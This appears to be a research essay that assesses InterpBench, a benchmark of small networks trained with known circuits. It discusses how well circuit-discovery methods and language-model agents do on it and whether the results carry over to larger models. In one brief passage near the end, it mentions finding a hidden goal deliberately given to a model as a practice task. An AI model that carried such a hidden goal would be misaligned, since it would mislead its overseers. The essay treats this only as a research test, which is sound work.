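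Several submissions matched or slightly beat the best earlier methods on faithfulness, though some did well on one model and badly on another. For example, the path method had a distance of 0.02 for IOI in GPT-2 small, but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5, where EAP-IG had 0.02 or less. Arad and colleagues give no score on the known IOI circuit for any of the top submissions, so it is unclear whether the more faithful circuits contained more of the correct edges. EAP-IG remains a common starting point, and Seth and colleagues recommend it as the default in their toolkit.

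Tan and colleagues used known circuits to train a discovery method. Their Graph Circuit Learning (GCL) represents each transformer as a graph and gives each edge gradients and the activations from a normal and a corrupted run. A graph neural network, which passes information between connected parts of a graph, then predicts whether each edge belongs to the circuit. The network was trained on 25 models with known circuits and tested on 16 others. Tan and colleagues also adapted PGExplainer, a method for explaining graph neural networks. Their version trains a small network on each transformer to find a mask that preserves the transformer's output.

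The argument for using a graph is that edges can interact. Tan and colleagues define the interaction between two edges as the effect of corrupting both minus the sum of their separate effects. In the backup example, the separate effects are zero and the joint effect is large, so scoring the edges independently misses the interaction. GCL reached a median AUROC of 0.946 on the test models, a modest gain over the 0.926 it reached when its edges could not exchange information. The adapted PGExplainer reached 0.950, and EAP-IG had the highest median.

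The ranking changed when Tan and colleagues computed AUROC from all the available thresholds instead of ten fixed circuit sizes. ACDC came first with a median of 0.979, followed by EAP-IG (0.975), plain EAP (0.960), GCL (0.945), edge SP (0.855) and node SP (0.848). ACDC and EAP-IG did well again, but plain EAP was now far ahead of SP, whereas in 2024 edge SP had beaten EAP with an effect size of 0.887. The cause of this reversal is unclear because the two studies used different sets of models, and Tan and colleagues tuned the methods' settings on a separate group of models. Still, the reversal suggests that plain EAP's poor result in 2024 does not hold for SIIT models in general.

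High AUROC scores can also make these methods seem more accurate than they are. Suppose a network has 110 edges, six of which belong to the true circuit. A method that ranks five false edges first and the six true ones next has an AUROC of 99/104, or about 0.95, but only one of its top six edges is correct. Tan and colleagues found a milder form of this problem. When they limited each circuit to the size of the true one, the median percentage of correct edges was 71% for ACDC, 60% for EAP, 58% for EAP-IG and 53% for GCL.

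They also had trouble finding enough distinct circuits. Of the 30 programs they tried to add, 21 produced networks that didn't reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, and one didn't compile in time. Of the 84 Tracr-based InterpBench models they considered, they found one defective and set aside 48 others as duplicates because their circuits were identical to those of eight models they kept.

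Duplicate circuits may also affect the 2024 statistics. Six of the 16 main tasks apply a rule to each token separately, such as reversing each word or classifying each emoji, so some of their circuits may be the same. Gupta and colleagues' tests treat the 16 models as independent. If several share a circuit, the p-values overstate the strength of the evidence.

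## What can InterpBench tell us about interpretability results on larger models?

Gupta and colleagues warned that results on InterpBench may not carry over to larger models. The InterpBench networks are tiny, and each does one algorithmic task, while a language model has to handle many subtasks to predict the next word. The IOI network, for instance, has 24 attention heads and six MLP blocks, with only 64 dimensions in its residual stream. The known circuits are smaller still. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, found an average of 1.94 heads and blocks in 84 of them. Some have only one head or block, while the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 heads.

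Gupta and colleagues also ruled out testing sparse autoencoders, because each of their networks performs only one task. Sparse autoencoders try to split a network's activations into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. In principle, a known circuit is a good test for them, because they should recover the values that the circuit's nodes compute. But they are meant for networks that store more features than they have dimensions, and Gupta and colleagues thought their networks had too few features for the results to mean much.

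### The worst-case argument

Gupta and colleagues still saw InterpBench as a "worst-case analysis". They argued that if a method can't find accurate circuits here, it won't give faithful results on state-of-the-art language models. The term is confusing because their argument depends on InterpBench being an easy case. A small circuit in a small network should be easier to find than one in a large model, so a method that fails on InterpBench should also fail on large models.

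This only follows if the large model shares the cause of the failure. SIIT networks have unusually small gradients, so a gradient-based method could fail on them and still work on a language model. Plain EAP may be an example. It did badly in the 2024 comparison, but in the MIB tests on GPT-2 small, its IOI circuits were about as faithful as EAP-IG's when both used corrupted inputs.

Other failures would probably carry over, such as a method missing edges that back each other up, since GPT-2 small has backup heads too. So when a method scores badly on InterpBench, we need to find out why it failed to know whether the result matters for larger models.

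It can be hard to tell why a method does badly on a known circuit but well on a larger model. In the MIB tests, exact edge patching scored below random on the known IOI circuit but found the most faithful IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. Perhaps its GPT-2 circuits contain many wrong edges and the faithfulness score doesn't reflect them. Or perhaps the SIIT network, or the list of edges that counts as its true circuit, is unrepresentative in a way that hurts this method. Because the two scores come from different networks, comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

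Measuring faithfulness on the SIIT network as well would help. If the circuits from exact patching reproduced that network's behaviour but contained few of the ground-truth edges, then either the faithfulness measure would be missing an error or the ground truth would be wrong. If the circuits were also unfaithful, the two measures would agree, and the difference in results would come from a difference between the networks.

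A good score is also limited evidence. It shows that a method can pick out a few known parts of a small network that performs only one task, which rules out some basic faults. It doesn't show that the method can separate one task's circuit from everything else a language model does, or that it can run on a large model with a reasonable amount of compute, which is a concern for ACDC.

### Known answers and realistic networks

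The researcher Zach Furman has raised a more general objection to interpretability benchmarks. Researchers who train a network in a realistic way can't be sure it learned the algorithm they expected, but if they force it to learn a particular algorithm, the training method or the algorithm may be unrealistic. InterpBench takes the second approach, so Furman thinks researchers can't simply try to maximise their scores on it, as developers do on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models.

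Gupta and colleagues made a similar criticism of compiled models, where a method can do well by exploiting the zeros. A method tuned on InterpBench might likewise become good at finding only SIIT circuits. The risk is greatest for a method like GCL, the graph neural network from the previous section, because it learned what circuits look like from SIIT networks.

Furman still considers tests with a known answer very valuable, including those that use modified training methods. In one of Furman's examples, from neuroscience, researchers applied standard methods for studying brains to a 6502 microprocessor, a chip whose workings are fully known. The methods produced plausible accounts that completely missed how the chip works, which nobody could have been sure of without already knowing the answer.

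The choice of tasks matters too. Evan Anders and Garriga-Alonso reviewed the 17 models in the first release and reported that some tasks didn't work as intended and others were pure memorisation. They considered cases 3, 4, 18, 19 and 21 the most robust. Yet cases 3 and 4 did poorly when Gupta and colleagues ablated all the nodes outside the circuit at once. The spam and emoji tasks, which need little more than a lookup table, kept perfect accuracy under the same test. Only a few models show this pattern, but it suggests that SIIT may produce its cleanest circuits on the least interesting tasks.

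### Several circuits in one network

According to Anders, reviewers of the InterpBench paper suggested sparse autoencoders and polysemanticity as promising next steps. A polysemantic neuron responds to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars in one well-known image network. Such neurons are a major obstacle to interpreting language models, and there is little pressure for them to form in a network with a single task.

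Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore used SIIT to train several circuits into the same network. They wrote four tasks by hand:

- checking whether brackets balance
- checking whether there are more opening than closing brackets
- removing consecutive duplicates
- removing any token that has appeared before

Each input began with a token that identified the task, and one attention head's role was to read it. The circuits used separate attention heads but shared MLP blocks.

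Combining tasks made the interchange interventions harder to define. Swapping in the task token from another input could make the high-level model run bracket balancing on a string of letters, so Anders and Garriga-Alonso replaced each invalid token with a random valid one. They wanted polysemantic neurons to arise naturally in training, so they did not force individual neurons to serve several circuits. Anders ran out of time to check whether any polysemantic neurons had arisen or to train sparse autoencoders on the networks.

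Anders also saw a "chicken-and-egg problem" in the planned test. If a sparse autoencoder failed to find the expected features, the autoencoder might be bad, or SIIT might not have worked as intended. Exact edge patching raises the same difficulty. Researchers can use a known circuit to judge a method only if they trust the circuit more than the method.

### Can language models explain the circuits?

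Circuit discovery finds the parts of a network that matter for a task, but it doesn't explain what each part does. Gupta and colleagues had described InterpBench as unsuitable for testing explanations in ordinary language. Khan and colleagues made it suitable by tracing each component of 84 circuits back to the line of the RASP program that it implements. They then wrote a short description of each of the 163 components and gave it one of five tags. For example, in the program that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are x, the MLP block that detects an x is an "indicator" and the head that averages over earlier positions is an "aggregator". They left out IOI because a language model might have memorized the published circuit.

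Their agent, HyVE, receives the known circuit and examples of the network's inputs and outputs. For each component, a language model writes code to examine the activations, proposes a role for the component, and tests the proposal by intervening on the network. If the test counts against the proposal, the model proposes another role, up to three in total. It receives the five tags only at the end.

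Two of the four models running HyVE, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also each graded the descriptions from 0 to 1. Khan and colleagues kept the lower grade, partly because a language model may favour its own output. On a sample of 17 components, these grades agreed well with human raters' grades. The last column of the table comes from a separate test on Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model.

| Model running HyVE | Correct tags | Description score | Tasks identified | Llama components explained correctly |
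|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | Not tested |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 components are "mappers" and an agent that always chose this tag would be right 44% of the time. The description scores are a better guide, and the best is 0.59. The three stronger models usually made sensible proposals but had trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Newer models may well be better at testing.

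Identifying the task was weak evidence that an agent understood the circuit. On 31 of the tasks, Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code, a general coding agent, the same information as HyVE but not HyVE's fixed procedure. Claude Code identified the task as often as HyVE did with the same underlying model. But it intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network.

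The Llama test gives some direct evidence on whether InterpBench results transfer. Khan and colleagues used a published circuit for adding three numbers and checked the roles of ten components by intervention. Gemini had the best description score on the InterpBench circuits but got seven of the ten Llama components wrong. Claude did well on both.

The exact ranking means little because it comes from a single circuit, but there is a plausible reason for Gemini's poor result. Some of the ten components looked important under the logit lens, which translates a network's intermediate activations into next-token predictions, but had little effect when researchers intervened on them. Gemini often treated such signals as evidence that a component caused the answer. An agent working on InterpBench rarely encounters such misleading components, because it receives the known circuit, and nearly every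 component in that circuit does something. The benchmark therefore hardly tested the skill that mattered most on Llama, which was telling components that affect the answer from those that only look important.

### Circuits in ordinary language models

Another problem is that the components that matter for one task in a language model may matter just as much for every other task. This can't happen in a network with only one task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for this problem in five models with between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks each. They used six tasks, including IOI, addition and multiple-choice science questions.

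For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they used EAP-IG to select the top 10% of components. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of the examples. They then zero-ablated the circuit and measured how far accuracy fell, both on its own task and on the others. If circuits are specific, a task should suffer most from losing its own circuit:

specificity gap = (drop on task A without A's circuit) − (average drop on A without another task's circuit)

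The gap was only 0.7 percentage points. The circuits mattered for most tasks, since ablating a random set of similar components did less damage. But removing the addition circuit, for example, hurt IOI about as much as removing the IOI circuit did. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they used mean ablation instead of zero ablation. A second discovery method, RelP, gave a larger gap of 5.4 points.

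The two methods also disagreed about which components belonged to a circuit, and the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. Li and Subramani measured overlap by dividing the number of components that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

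Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 points for EAP-IG and 26.8 for RelP, but they varied from one example to the next. With EAP-IG, the task's circuit typically covered 3.9% of the neurons selected for a single example, compared with 88.6% for circuits made of heads and blocks. In the one model where Li and Subramani tried sparse autoencoder features, the results were close to those for neurons.

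EAP-IG was among the best methods on InterpBench, and we couldn't have predicted any of this from its good scores there. EAP-IG may still be right about the language models, since, as Li and Subramani point out, a model may really reuse the same parts for many tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components that all six circuits shared were MLP blocks, which could plausibly do general work that every task needs. But EAP-IG might also overestimate the importance of MLP blocks whatever the task.

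Networks like those Anders and Garriga-Alonso trained could help distinguish between these explanations, because their circuits share MLP blocks by design but use different attention heads. If EAP-IG found the shared blocks but missed the heads, the method would probably be at fault. Researchers could also run RelP on the same networks to see which method comes closer to the known circuits. Furman's worry would still apply, but the results would at least be relevant to a problem that language models have.

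### Gupta's later verdict

In a later retrospective on a personal page, online by May 2026, Gupta describes InterpBench as "super elegant and interesting at the time" but "completely useless". The tone is joking, but Gupta gives specific reasons under the general complaint that "Things don't scale".

Gupta complains that the team took far too long to get the method working even on Tracr programs. Later experience supports this, since the MIB team's small IOI network took days to train and most of the programs that Tan and colleagues tried to add failed. Gupta also complains that researchers have to add superposition between nodes artificially. Anders and Garriga-Alonso hoped to get polysemantic neurons without forcing them, but they never checked whether they had, so their work doesn't address this complaint.

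Gupta's other reason is that the number of interventions "blows up exponentially if done naively". To be sure that the nodes outside a circuit do nothing, researchers would have to swap every combination of them, and n nodes have 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. GPT-2 small has 130 heads and blocks outside the published IOI circuit, so researchers would have to test about 10³⁹ combinations.

This is probably the weakest of the three reasons. Training doesn't have to cover every combination, just as it doesn't have to cover every possible input. Anders's version of SIIT swaps only a random selection of outside nodes at each step, and the later models did well when Geng and colleagues resampled everything outside the circuit at once. We don't know whether random selection would be enough in a network the size of GPT-2 small.

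Gupta goes further and says that "Activation-based circuit discovery is doomed", adding that we now have reasoning models and large clusters of agents. Gupta seems to mean that a circuit explains how a network produces one output from one input, while the behaviour that worries safety researchers now happens over long chains of reasoning and many actions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* similarly expresses disappointment with progress in ambitious mechanistic interpretability and notes that most existing techniques struggle with agentic behaviour and long chains of thought.

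But it also recommends practising on tasks that give clear feedback, such as finding a hidden goal that researchers have deliberately given a model. This is still a test against a known answer, but the answer is a fact about the model's behaviour, which is much easier to train into a large model than a complete circuit.

InterpBench has some use as a way to test methods, so "completely useless" is too harsh. Geng and colleagues used its circuits to show that a common faithfulness score can rate the worse of two circuits higher, and Khan and colleagues used them to find out where language-model agents go wrong. Gupta's criticism is better supported for large models, because in both the MIB tests and the Llama test, the ranking on known circuits differed from the ranking on an ordinary language model. A member of the InterpBench team was more hopeful than Gupta, telling Furman it was still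 plausible that a better-executed version, or an equivalent for other interpretability tools, could lead to progress.
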